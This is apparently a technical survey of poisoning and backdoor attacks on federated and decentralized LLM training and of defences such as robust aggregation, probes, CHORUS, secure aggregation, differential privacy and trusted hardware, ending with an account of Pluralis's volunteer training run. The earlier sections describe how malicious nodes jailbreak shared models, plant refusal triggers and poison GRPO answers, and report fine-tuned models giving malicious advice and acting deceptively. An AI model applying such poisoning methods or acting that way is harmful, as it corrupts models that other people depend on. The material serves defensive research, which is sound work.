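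The set-up also made it hard for these rules to work, because the server received only three updates per round. Malicious nodes were in the majority in about 18% of rounds, and no rule can guarantee anything in that case. Krum's original guarantee requires more than three updates, so it never applied here.

### Repair after aggregation

In Ye and colleagues' own defence, the server fine-tunes the combined adapter after the last round, without trying to identify malicious nodes. This takes 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Some examples pair harmful requests with safe responses, and others pair ordinary requests with helpful responses so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. The server can take these examples from an existing dataset, have another language model generate them, or generate them with the damaged model itself. To get safe responses, the server adds a reminder that the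 request is dangerous to each harmful request.

Data from another model worked best and made the shared model safer than it had been without an attack. The repair is a second round of safety training, so part of that gain doesn't come from undoing the attack. When Ye and colleagues applied the same step to the unattacked WildChat model, its share of safe responses rose from 43% to 75%. The repair also requires a server that all the participants trust to make the final changes to the model.

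It had little effect on helpfulness when the examples came from another model, changing the score by between −0.27 and +0.09 points on the ten-point test. With the model's own examples, the score fell by up to 0.41 points.

### Attacks on models that already refuse

In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) tested four chat models that already had safety training. Fifteen nodes, all taking part in every round, fine-tuned each model on medical or mathematical questions. Before fine-tuning, the models gave harmful responses to fewer than 4% of harmful requests. With one or five malicious nodes, the rate exceeded 70% by round 20 in most tests with low-rank adapters. Two methods that train fewer parameters were less vulnerable, with typical rates of 40% to 60%, but they did not reliably improve medical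 accuracy.

They then tested four robust rules on one of the models, Phi-3.5-Mini, with three malicious nodes and twelve honest ones. DnC looks for outliers along the direction in which the updates differ most. ClippedClustering shortens long updates and keeps the largest group that points in similar directions. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that received a harmful response.

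| Rule | Honest nodes all have medical data | All have maths data | Half have each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.5% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.5% | 40.5% | 80.0% |
| Geometric median | 83.5% | 46.5% | 76.0% |
| DnC | 1.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0% | 3.0% | 81.0% |

The server received all fifteen updates every time, so a malicious majority cannot explain these failures. With ClippedClustering, a server can sometimes recognise this attack when the honest nodes do similar work. But every rule failed when half of the honest nodes had medical data and half had maths data. Federations of organisations with different specialities are closer to this mixed case.

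In another test, three malicious nodes trained alongside nine honest ones, but only in the first rounds. The share of harmful responses rose to as much as 65% within five rounds and stayed at about that level after the attackers left. Many backdoors in image models fade under honest training, but medical questions contain few harmful requests, so training on them does little to restore the model's refusals.

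Training on safety data in the last few rounds brought the rate below 10%. Li and colleagues warn that this greatly reduces accuracy, but accuracy on the medical questions the nodes were training for fell by at most 3%. The largest drop, 20% for one model, was on maths questions, which were not part of the training.

### Recognising harmful updates with a trained probe

Robust rules compare updates without any information about what a harmful one looks like. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier, or *probe*, to recognise harmful updates. Before the run, they simulated honest and malicious nodes, labelled the resulting updates, and trained the probe to distinguish the two kinds using the changes in the adapter's $B$ matrices in the first layer. During the run, the server gives less weight to nodes whose updates the probe classifies as malicious, and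 skips a round if nearly all of the updates are classified this way.

They used much the same set-up as Ye and colleagues, with the newer models Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one test on Llama, two malicious nodes out of ten reduced safe responses from 76% to 21%, and three reduced them to 15%. With three malicious nodes, none of the seven existing defences achieved more than 21% safe responses on any combination of datasets. The best version of the probe raised safe responses from 15% to 77%, and still achieved 75% when half the nodes were malicious.

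So honest and malicious updates do differ, contrary to what Ye and colleagues concluded, but the difference is hard to find without labelled examples. The need for these examples is also the method's main weakness. Tao and colleagues trained the probe on other examples from the same datasets they used in the attacks, and a real attacker may use a different kind of data. Each base model needs its own probe, and all nodes must start their adapters from the same random numbers that were used when training the probe. The probe also becomes less reliable as training goes on, because the updates change in character.

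The best version avoids that last problem by having each node train a second adapter that only the probe uses. This relies on the node to train both adapters on the same data, but an attacker who controls the node's software could train the second one on harmless data.

### A backdoor that spreads from neighbour to neighbour

Malicious nodes can also make a model refuse too much. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) showed that nodes that train on refusals about one topic can make the shared model decline requests on that topic, and that the refusal rate rises with the share of malicious nodes. These refusals are hard to recognise as sabotage because a well-behaved model also refuses some requests.

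Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied a backdoor of this kind in gossip averaging. Sixteen nodes, each with three neighbours, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat or Qwen3-8B for 24 rounds on data that differed from node to node. One of the nodes was an attacker that trained its adapter to refuse any request containing a certain word. Each node averaged its own adapter equally with those of its three neighbours, so the attacker had a quarter of the weight in each neighbour's average, despite being only a sixteenth of the network.

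By the end, the attacker's neighbours refused an average of 48% to 63% of requests containing the word, depending on the model and dataset. In one setting, the worst-affected honest node refused 78% of them, compared with 5% without an attacker. The honest nodes never trained on a poisoned example, but they absorbed part of the backdoor from the attacker and passed it on in their own adapters. The effect was barely visible for about ten rounds and then grew quickly, so early tests would have found nothing. Results varied widely between the three runs of each experiment.

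No node in such a network receives all the updates, which rules out most methods of finding outliers. In Biswas and colleagues' defence, CHORUS, each node instead runs the adapters it receives and tests how they behave.

1. *Copying refusals.* The node shows the adapter a few sample requests and answers, one of which pairs a word of the node's own choosing with a refusal. It then sends a new request containing that word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal far more readily than a clean one, even though the word is not the attacker's. All the nodes that received the same adapter share their scores and reject it by majority vote.
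2. *Memorised sentences.* The node collects sentences that the adapter may have memorised as its refusal. For each sentence $y$, it measures how much the adapter's log-probability of $y$ rises when $y$ appears as an example in the prompt. Call this rise $\Delta(y)$. An adapter that has memorised $y$ already gives it a high probability, so the example hardly matters. The node compares the rise with that of its own adapter:

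$$r(y) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{received}}(y)}{\Delta_{\text{own}}(y)}$$

The ratio is near 1 if neither adapter has memorised the sentence and near 0 if only the received one has. The node first discards stock phrases that its own adapter also predicts well. It rejects an adapter that fails either test.

In the main experiments, CHORUS caught the attacker's adapter every time and wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest ones. The neighbours' average refusal rate fell to 2.2% or less. Biswas and colleagues tried the tests separately in one setting, where each caught only about nine in ten of the attacker's adapters.

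The extra messages are tiny, but training took three to four times as long because the nodes generated so much text. The method also works only if most of each node's neighbours are honest. Both tests measure refusals, so they do not show whether CHORUS would catch a backdoor that made the model give false or harmful answers.

### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a model generates answers and learns from the score, or reward, each answer receives. Nodes can share this work by exchanging answers, which are short texts, instead of gradients or parameters. Each node then computes its own update from all the nodes' answers. The nodes don't average their updates, so robust aggregation does not apply.

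Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, presented the first attacks on this arrangement. They used GRPO, a popular method that compares several answers to the same question. If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its *advantage* is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose two of four answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones have −1. Every word of an answer gets that answer's advantage. If an attacker adds an irrelevant sentence to a correct solution, the sentence also gets +1, and the honest models learn to write it.

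In the main tests, one of four nodes was malicious, and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. After 40 training iterations, an irrelevant phrase appeared in almost all of the honest models' answers. An attack that taught false arithmetic, such as 2 + 2 = 5, succeeded about 90% of the time. More than half of the programs that the honest models wrote came to include a code library that an attacker could control. A fourth attack more than doubled the length of answers, which makes a model more expensive to run.

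An attacker is more powerful if each node chooses its own questions and supplies all the answers, because no honest answers then compete with the poisoned ones. When all nodes answered the same questions, the attack failed if the malicious share was very low. Withholding the correct solutions from the nodes did not help, because attackers could use the model's most common answer as a good guess at the solution.

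Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. In one, which requires all nodes to hold the same model, each node checks whether every word of an answer is among the 50 to which the model assigns the highest probability at that point. This stopped the irrelevant phrase and the code library. It did not stop the false arithmetic, because "5" was likely enough to pass, or the long answers, because the model itself had generated them.

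The second defence has a separate language model judge every answer. It also stopped the phrase and the library, and the honest models unlearned the false arithmetic after about 50 iterations, but long answers still got through. The judge accepted only about 75% of good solutions, so honest nodes would lose some of their work. A larger judge was not always better, since one with 32 billion parameters accepted 37% of the answers containing the irrelevant phrase, while one with 14 billion accepted about 4%. The attackers did not try to deceive the judge, though real attackers probably would.

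Rejecting answers with unusual rewards would be a poor substitute, because a correct answer early in training is a rare outlier that the model needs to learn from.

### Could narrow harmful data cause broad misbehaviour?

The attacks described so far taught a model the behaviour the attacker wanted. Harmful training of a single model can also affect its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans.

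How far this happens depends on the data and the model. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that 500 different examples caused little misalignment in these experiments, while 6,000 caused a great deal. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found a misalignment rate of up to 60% after training on one 5% subset of the harmful data, but only 20% after training on another. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and that stopping training early avoided it in most cases.

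Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether harmful data from a narrow domain at one node can make a federated model misbehave broadly. Ye and colleagues measured general helpfulness and responses to harmful requests, which doesn't answer this question.

The closest experiments are on *model merging*, in which developers combine finished adapters once, without the repeated rounds of federated training. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) merged adapters that had become broadly misaligned through training on bad medical or financial advice. An equal mix of the medical and financial adapters kept 92% to 95% of the two originals' average broad misalignment. An equal mix of a misaligned adapter and a harmless one kept about 1%.

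The narrow behaviour was more durable than the broad misalignment. When a harmless adapter made up 40% of the mix, one model kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. A developer who tested that merged model only on general questions could miss the bad medical advice.

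## Can a server check updates it is not allowed to see?

Many of the defences described so far need individual updates. The median sorts them, Krum measures the distances between them, and a trained probe classifies them one at a time. But when federated learning uses private data, operators often hide individual updates from the server, because an update can reveal the examples a node trained on.

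### What an update reveals

Suppose a model predicts a number from three inputs as $w \cdot x + b$, and its loss is half the squared error. If the error on one example is $e$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = e\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = e$$

Dividing the gradient for the weights by the gradient for $b$ gives the input $x$ exactly. If a node sends (6, 0, −3) for the weights and 3 for $b$, its example was (2, 0, −1). Averaging over many examples blurs the result, but sometimes not enough to hide the data. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites several attacks that reconstructed private data from gradients, and others that extracted it by first altering the shared model.

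Updates from models trained on text are especially revealing. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) points out that a keyboard model usually has some parameters for each word, and that their gradient is zero unless the person typed that word. The non-zero entries in a phone's update therefore show which words its owner recently typed. The server needs only the sum of the updates, which shows that somebody in the group typed a word but not who.

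### Secure aggregation

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) gave the standard method for computing that sum in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. Every pair of nodes agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one node adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose three nodes hold 2, 5 and −1. Nodes 1 and 2 share the mask 7, nodes 1 and 3 share −3, and nodes 2 and 3 share 4.

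| Node | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +7, −3 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | −7, +4 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | +3, −4 | −2 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The total is correct because each mask is added once and subtracted once. In the real protocol, numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, and masks can fall anywhere in the range. A masked value is therefore equally likely to be any number in that range, so by itself it reveals nothing about the original value. To reduce traffic, two nodes agree on one short secret and each expand it into the same long list of masks, one per parameter.

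If node 3 disconnects before sending its value, the server gets 6 + 2 = 8, although the two remaining values add up to 7. The extra 1 comes from the masks shared with node 3, which no longer cancel. Each node therefore gives the others shares of its secret in advance, so that a large enough group can reconstruct a missing node's masks. But if node 3 was just slow and its −2 arrives afterwards, the server can remove the masks and find its real value, −1. To prevent this, each node adds a second mask of its own. The others help the server remove either a node's shared masks or its own mask, but never both.

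With 1,024 nodes and about a million parameters, the protocol needs 1.73 times as much traffic as sending the updates openly. Each node's work also grows in proportion to the number of nodes. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* later introduced a protocol in which this work grows much more slowly.

Secure aggregation hides a node's value only among the values of other honest nodes. If nodes 2 and 3 send the server their values, it can subtract them from the total to find node 1's. A dishonest server could also create fake nodes, so the strongest version of the protocol requires a trusted register of identities.

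### What the server loses

Suppose three nodes' values have a total of 6 and a median of 2. The values 0, 0 and 6 have the same total but a median of 0, so the server can't compute a median from the total. Nor can it compute the distances that Krum needs. The server can't clip updates either. It can ask the nodes to clip their own, but a Byzantine node will ignore the request. *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that masking allows an attacker to submit any parameters.

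If node 3 enters −1,000,000 instead of −1, the total is −999,993. The server can detect the error but can't identify the node responsible, so it has to discard the whole round. A smaller false value would leave the total plausible.

Some defences need only the total of all clients' updates. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) mentions one that changes only the parameters with the largest total updates, and another that clips the total and adds noise. These defences can reduce the damage from a bad update but not eliminate it.

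### Robust rules on group totals

The server can recover some control by dividing the nodes into groups, running secure aggregation within each group, and taking the median of the group averages. This is bucketing with the individual updates in each bucket hidden, so one Byzantine node can corrupt its group's average. With 100 nodes in ten equal groups, five Byzantine nodes in different groups can move the median arbitrarily far, whereas a median of the individual updates would tolerate 49 Byzantine nodes. If the server assigns groups at random, five Byzantine nodes fall in five different groups in about a third of rounds.

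Smaller groups tolerate more Byzantine nodes but give less privacy. In a group of two, each node's update is mixed with only one other. Groups also must not overlap within a round, because the difference between two totals could reveal a single update.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues describe a related defence that trains several models on random subsets of the nodes and combines their outputs by vote for each prediction. The operator must train and run several models instead of one.

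### Proofs that an update is small

Cryptography can also show that a hidden update obeys a size limit. In RoFL, each node sends a *commitment* to every entry $w$ of its update, which fixes the value without revealing it. The commitment contains the number $g^w h^r$, where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is a random mask. The arithmetic is of a kind in which raising to a power is easy but working back to a large exponent is infeasible. Multiplying two commitments adds the values inside them:

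$$g^{w_1}h^{r_1} \cdot g^{w_2}h^{r_2} = g^{w_1+w_2}\,h^{r_1+r_2}$$

The server multiplies all the commitments and uses secure aggregation to learn the sum of the masks, but no single mask. It can then remove the $h$ part and find the total by search, because the total is small enough. Each node also attaches a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows the server that a committed value is within the limit without revealing anything else about it.

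Limiting the length of the whole update takes an extra step because numbers wrap around. If they wrap at 97, then 14² = 196 becomes 2, so a large entry could look small. RoFL therefore requires a proof for each entry as well as for the sum of the squares.

The server can set the limit at, say, 1.5 times the median of the lengths that nodes report. It doesn't need to verify the reports, because a minority of false ones has limited effect on the median.

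The proofs take a lot of time and bandwidth. For an update with 262,000 entries and a limit on each entry, a node needed 154 seconds on a fast machine and 477 on a slow one. It had to upload 51 megabytes, 48 times the size of the plain update. At that rate, the upload for a model with one billion parameters would be nearly 200 gigabytes.

The server can save computation by checking only a random sample of entries. It picks the sample after the nodes have committed to their updates, so they cannot tailor the updates to pass the check. If at least 0.5% of the entries break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has at most a one in 100 million chance of missing them all. Sampling reduced the time from 154 seconds to 9. In a full training run with 48 nodes and an image model of 273,000 parameters, a round took 131 seconds, compared with 21 for secure aggregation alone.

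Such a sample would usually miss one enormous error that an attacker puts into a single parameter. Lycklama and colleagues think exploiting this would take an extremely sophisticated attack, but *ByzSFL* (2025) warns that in a similar system, small deviations in a few entries could compromise the whole model.

EIFFeL can enforce more kinds of rules. Each node splits its update into shares and sends them to the other nodes, which jointly check the update without being able to read it. The server can set any test that works on one update at a time, such as whether it points in roughly the same direction as an update computed from public data. EIFFeL removes updates that fail and continues the round, as long as fewer than about a third of the nodes are malicious. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues criticise RoFL because one invalid update forces the server to abandon the round, so an attacker could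 stall training.

A round of EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds with 100 nodes, 10 of them malicious, and 1,000 numbers per update. The time grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. For larger models, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compressed each update to at most 10,000 numbers, which reduced accuracy on photographs by about 7%.

EIFFeL can't run Krum, which compares updates with one another. An earlier system, BREA, can run MultiKrum on hidden updates, but it reveals the distance between every pair of updates. With 250 nodes, it also took 18.5 times as long as EIFFeL.

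Newer protocols have reduced this overhead. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) reports less than 80 seconds of computation per node for updates with 250,000 entries. According to *Armadillo* (2025), ACORN's proofs are much smaller than RoFL's, and one version of ACORN can also identify cheaters.

*Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) explains that checks become more efficient if two or more servers share the work and do not collude. But Lycklama and colleagues learned from companies that organisations had struggled to set this up, even with an outside non-profit running one of the servers.

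### What a size limit cannot catch

A size limit prevents one node from outweighing all the others in a single round, but it doesn't restrict what the model learns from the update. Lycklama and colleagues tested this with one malicious node in every round, among 30 nodes for handwritten digits and 40 for photographs. They set the limit at 1.5 times the median update length.

A backdoor that targeted common inputs, such as ordinary 7s, stayed below 10% success. For backdoors that targeted rare inputs, success rose gradually, reaching 50% after 75 rounds on European-style 7s and 500 rounds on Southwest Airlines planes. The model also memorised images of random noise in fewer than 100 rounds. Adding a small pattern of pixels to common images made them rare enough for the attack to work.

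An attacker can do this with data poisoning alone, so a proof that it computed its update correctly would not help either. Lycklama and colleagues consider the threat small for phones because the server is unlikely to pick the same attacker round after round, whereas in a small consortium it would.

### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

*Differential privacy* is a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result only slightly. In federated training, the operator usually achieves it by clipping each update to a maximum length $\rho$, summing the clipped updates, and adding random noise with standard deviation $z\rho$ to every parameter.

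Google states its guarantees in a measure called zCDP. If one phone's data can shift everything the run releases by at most $s$ standard deviations of the noise, the *privacy budget* is $s^2/2$, and a smaller budget means more privacy. Google reports a budget of 0.215 for one of its keyboard models, which corresponds to a shift of 0.66 standard deviations. If the odds that a particular phone took part were even to begin with, someone using the released models to guess whether it did would be right at most 63% of the time.

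The same guarantee limits sabotage. With this budget, a harmful outcome that has a 1% chance without one phone's data has at most about a 5% chance with it. But ten cooperating phones can shift the results ten times as far, which raises that limit to nearly 100%.

If phones clip their own updates, an honest person's privacy requires only that their own phone does so, but limiting sabotage requires the attacker's phone to clip too. Under secure aggregation, the server cannot see the size of each update, so the operator would also need each phone to prove that its update is within the limit.

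Noise does more harm in small federations. With $z = 5$, the noise in the average update has a standard deviation of $0.001\rho$ per parameter for 5,000 phones and $0.5\rho$ for ten hospitals. Noise also obscures rare data, whether they come from honest clients or attackers. Lycklama and colleagues expect this to weaken backdoors on rare inputs, but warn of trade-offs with accuracy and fairness.

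### Protected hardware

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a computer where a program can run without the machine's owner being able to read its memory. The hardware can also issue an *attestation*, a signed statement identifying the program that is running, which nodes can check before they send anything. A program in a TEE can read individual updates, so it could apply the median or Krum and release only the result.

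*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes several uses of trusted execution environments (TEEs). Meta's Papaya system combines updates in TEEs on the server. Intel's OpenFL can also run TEEs on the nodes, which lets the server check the code that produced an update. This blocks altered updates but not bad training data. Google has moved the whole training process into TEEs on its servers.

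Participants then have to trust the hardware and its makers. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have security limitations. One is *side channels*, which let an observer infer secrets from, for example, how long a calculation takes.

### Google's keyboard

Google has used these methods in a deployed product, its Gboard keyboard. The earlier system hid the phones' updates with techniques such as secure aggregation and let each phone contribute only once in a set period, such as six days. Google calculated the privacy budget from the times at which rounds finished.

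Google trained a Japanese model for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones per round. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished one. The server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or at unpopular times.

In the new system, phones upload encrypted training examples instead of updates.

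1. The phone downloads an encryption key and an *access policy*, which contains the exact program that may process its data.
2. It checks that a public log lists both the policy and the software that manages the keys.
3. It encrypts its examples, ties them to the policy and uploads them.
4. The key manager, which itself runs in TEEs, gives the decryption key only to a TEE running the approved program.
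5. The program trains the model and releases versions of it with differential privacy. After a set time, such as 30 days, the key manager stops giving out the key.

This departs from the original idea of federated learning, in which examples never leave the phone. In 2024, Google redefined the term around participants' control over their data, without specifying where the computation happens.

For a Japanese model, the new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them equally. Because all the uploads are available from the start, the program can space out each phone's contributions, which reduces the noise needed. After 5,000 rounds of training an English model, each phone had contributed to at most three rounds, at least 1,822 rounds apart. In the earlier system, a phone could contribute to eight rounds, as few as 561 apart. The earlier system would have needed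 almost twice as much noise for the same privacy budget.

Google then compared an English model from the new system with the one already in use, each on 3.5 million phones. People typed about as fast with either model and changed its suggestions about as often. The privacy budget fell from 0.641 to 0.215, which means the best possible method of guessing whether a phone took part would be right 63% of the time instead of 71%. Training the new model took three weeks instead of two months.

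| | Earlier system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| What phones send | Updates, with measures such as secure aggregation to hide them | Encrypted training examples |
| What Google can see | Combined updates and the resulting models | Models with noise added, and which uploads each round used but not their contents |
| What outsiders can check | With much effort, the code on the phone | Also the programs that process the data on the server |

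Anyone can read the approved programs in the public log and confirm how they protect privacy. The sample policy in Daly and colleagues' paper stops the program if its privacy budget exceeds 0.58. Google can still leave some settings and some processing of individual people's data unpublished, but auditors can check from the public program that these do not weaken the privacy guarantee.

Outsiders can verify the privacy protection, but not that the training data are genuine. The new design prevents model poisoning by phones, because they no longer compute updates, but a phone can still upload false text. The design also gives some protection against the operator. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* warns that a compromised server could change the nodes' weights or help malicious nodes plant a backdoor. Outsiders could find such a change in the new system's public program, but perhaps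 not in its unpublished settings.

So far, Google has used the system for models with up to 10 million parameters, on as few as 14 machines. Daly and colleagues say that much larger models may need GPUs inside the protected environment and faster communication between machines.

### Debugging without reading the data

If a Gboard model makes strange suggestions, Google's engineers can't look through the training examples for the cause. They can test the finished model, or compare two models on real phones as in the English test. They can also ask statistical questions about the data and receive answers with noise added.

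*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that processes people's data in trusted execution environments (TEEs) and applies differential privacy to every result it releases. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), Gboard already uses this approach to find words missing from its vocabulary.

Counts with added noise are good for finding common faults but poor for finding backdoors with rare triggers. For example, if an app update garbled accented letters on one type of phone, an engineer could count unknown words by type of phone, with noise of about 100 added to each count. A garbled word on 40,000 phones would stand out, but the noise would hide an attacker's trigger phrase on 20 phones.

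Engineers also have to plan their questions ahead. Phones upload data only for the programs listed in the access policy, so a question that none of those programs can answer requires new uploads. Every answer reveals a little about the data and uses some of the privacy budget.

Engineers could instead read *synthetic data*, artificial examples generated to resemble the private ones. *How to DP-fy Your Data* calls this a promising use of TEEs, and Daly and colleagues have begun to explore it. However, differentially private synthetic data cannot reliably reproduce text that appears on only a few phones.

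Restarting after a crash can leak information. If the program repeated a round with fresh noise, Google could average the two results to remove some of the noise. The key manager therefore records the latest release and blocks restarts from any earlier point. If the program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it can resume from the end of round 200 or later.

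## What went wrong when volunteers trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model?

An open training run over the internet depends on strangers' machines, which can slow down or disconnect at any moment. From 14 May to 23 June 2026, the company Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, a language model with 8.6 billion parameters, on its own machines and volunteers' GPUs. The company's paper, *Agora*, describes in detail what broke.

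The model trained on 500 billion tokens of educational web text in 40 days. In all, 330 volunteer nodes took part, about 60 of them at a time. They joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting every return separately.

### How the run worked

The model had seven pipeline stages. The first and last stages had six layers each, and the five middle stages had four. Each node held one stage, and 8 to 16 nodes usually held copies, or *replicas*, of the same stage.

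Machines called trainers, which needed no GPU, sent the text through the stages. In the *forward pass*, a trainer sent a sequence to one replica of the first stage, forwarded the result to a replica of the second stage, and so on until the last stage computed the loss. In the *backward pass*, the trainer went through the stages in reverse, and each replica computed the gradients for its own parameters. Trainers favoured fast replicas and skipped any that did not respond.

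At the minimum connection speed of 200 megabits per second, sending one stage's result for one sequence would have taken more than three seconds. Pluralis designed the model so that nodes could describe each result with one-hundredth as many numbers and reconstruct it exactly.

Once the replicas of a stage had together processed 2,048 sequences, which took about 50 seconds, each replica took an optimiser step using only the gradients from its own share. Every 20 steps, the replicas averaged 5% of their parameters, giving more weight to replicas that had processed more sequences. Each round covered a different slice of the parameters, so averaging all of them took 20 rounds, or 400 steps.

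Replicas kept training while the average was being computed, so copying the average would have erased the progress they made in the meantime. Instead, each replica added the difference between the average and its own value at the start of the round. Suppose a parameter was 2.0 when the round started and had reached 2.1 by the time an average of 1.8 arrived. The replica would add −0.2 (1.8 − 2.0) to 2.1 and continue from 1.9.

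*AsyncMesh* (Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues, 2026) proved that disagreement between replicas shrinks to zero on average under this kind of scheme. The proof assumes that all replicas use the same settings and similar data, and that the learning rate is small relative to the share of parameters averaged. The paper's experiments, with models of up to one billion parameters, used ordinary learning rates and still matched lock-step training.

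### Drift between replicas

Pluralis had shuffled the text, so the replicas all trained on similar data. They still drifted apart because each trained on a different random sample. Pluralis measured the drift by how much each parameter varied across replicas, which is the consensus distance divided by the number of parameters.

This variance grew in proportion to the number of steps since the last averaging. Independent random movements would produce the same pattern, because their variances add up. The typical distance between replicas doubles when the number of steps quadruples.

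Pluralis saved the parameters every 500 steps. Replicas typically differed from one another by slightly more than their average had moved since the previous save, which suggested they should average more often. Pluralis' *Training Architecture* describes a later version in which replicas average every 5 steps and a full pass takes 100 steps instead of 400.

Drift was greatest in the first third of the run and then declined, broadly in line with the learning rate. It was lower in the first stage, which ran only on Pluralis' machines, than in the middle stages. All these measurements come from the company's own nodes, and volunteers' replicas probably drifted further because they missed more of the averaging.

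### Failed averaging rounds

Drift in the middle stages rose sharply around steps 10,000, 40,000 and 50,000, when many nodes failed to complete the averaging. In each round, some nodes act as *reducers*. A reducer collects its part of the slice from every replica, computes the average and sends it back. Transfers both to and from the reducer can fail.

- *A replica's parameters do not reach the reducer in time.* The reducer averages the others. If one of 16 replicas is missing, the reducer has received 94% of what it expected.
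- *The average does not reach the replica.* The replica keeps its own values for that part. Most often, a node missed the results of one of the four reducers and received 75% of the averages. The next chance to average those parameters came 400 steps later, by which time they had drifted for 800 steps, with about twice the usual variance.

The second direction, in which reducers send results back to nodes, was less reliable. In the middle stage that *Agora* examines most closely, reducers received 99% to 100% of the parameters on average, but many nodes did not get all the results back.

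If a reducer fails, no replica receives the average for the part that reducer handles. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes this problem in Pluralis's previous run, Node0-7.5B, in 2025. Volunteers acted as reducers in that run, and some nodes averaged with only 10% of their peers. For Pluralis-8B, the company used only its own machines as reducers.

It is unclear why so many rounds failed. Nodes had 150 seconds to finish each round, and a volunteer's connection should have been fast enough to finish in 50. The gaps between arriving pieces of data were rarely long enough to explain the failures, so slow uploads were probably not the main cause. *Agora* suggests brief connection failures, nodes leaving, irregular network delays and slow delivery of the finished averages.

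### A mass departure

Near step 40,000, many volunteer nodes left at the same time. The loss was briefly unstable, then recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. At 50 seconds per step, that is a day or more.

Pluralis does not say why the nodes left. Its *What is Agora?* lists machines from large cloud providers and GPU marketplaces, as well as home computers, among the contributors to its runs. An outage at one provider can therefore remove many nodes at once.

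*Agora* also states that the sharp rises in drift had no measurable effect on the loss. But one rise occurred near step 40,000, at the same time as the mass departure of nodes and the disturbance in the loss. The live run cannot show how much of that disturbance came from failed averaging and how much from the nodes leaving.

Departures can also slow the whole run, because the pipeline moves at the speed of its slowest stage. Around step 38,000, throughput fell when one middle stage lost much of its computing power. To limit this, Pluralis assigned each new volunteer to a stage that needed more capacity. Each of the five middle stages had about a fifth of the volunteers throughout the run.

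### Warm-up for new nodes

New nodes could also disrupt training. A volunteer's node started from a saved copy of its stage, which Pluralis updated every 500 steps, or about every seven hours. By the time the download finished, the parameters were out of date, and averaging them in would have set back the other replicas. New nodes therefore went through two warm-up phases.

1. For 400 steps, the node received averages but contributed nothing to them, and trainers sent it no text. This was long enough for one full pass over the parameters.
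2. For another 100 steps, it processed text but still had no weight in the averages. This gave its optimiser, AdamW, time to replace its outdated running averages of recent gradients. By the end, the old average of squared gradients had only 0.6% of its original weight.

Together, the phases took about seven hours. Nodes also could not join within two steps of an averaging round. Pluralis' *Fault Tolerance* explains that a node joining during a round could download partly updated parameters.

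Neither the loss nor the gradients jumped when nodes finished warming up. Pluralis concluded that the method worked, but did not report a comparison run without it. The company has since shortened the phases to 50 and 20 steps, according to its *Running Agora*.

Warm-up unexpectedly caused some stages to complete fewer steps than others. In the second phase of warm-up, a node processed sequences that did not count towards its stage's target of 2,048. If one of 16 equally fast replicas is warming up, the stage must process about 2,185 sequences to complete a step, so it completes 15 steps while the other stages complete 16. In practice, new nodes received less work than in this example, but the lag never corrected itself because the first and last stages had no nodes warming up. By the end of the run, the most and least advanced stages were 540 steps apart, or 0.9% of the total.

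Each middle stage had about 134 joins, so a lag of four steps per join would explain the gap. The gap did little harm because every stage still processed the same text, and the lagging stages just lowered their learning rates slightly later than the others.

### Slow coordination

Nodes found one another through a *distributed hash table*, a directory stored in pieces across the nodes themselves. When volunteers joined, reading or writing an entry took nine to ten times as long, with the slowest requests taking several seconds. The number of nodes doubled, but they completed about 20% fewer reads and 60% fewer writes per minute. A request might have to pass through a slow volunteer's machine, or the machine holding the entry might have left.

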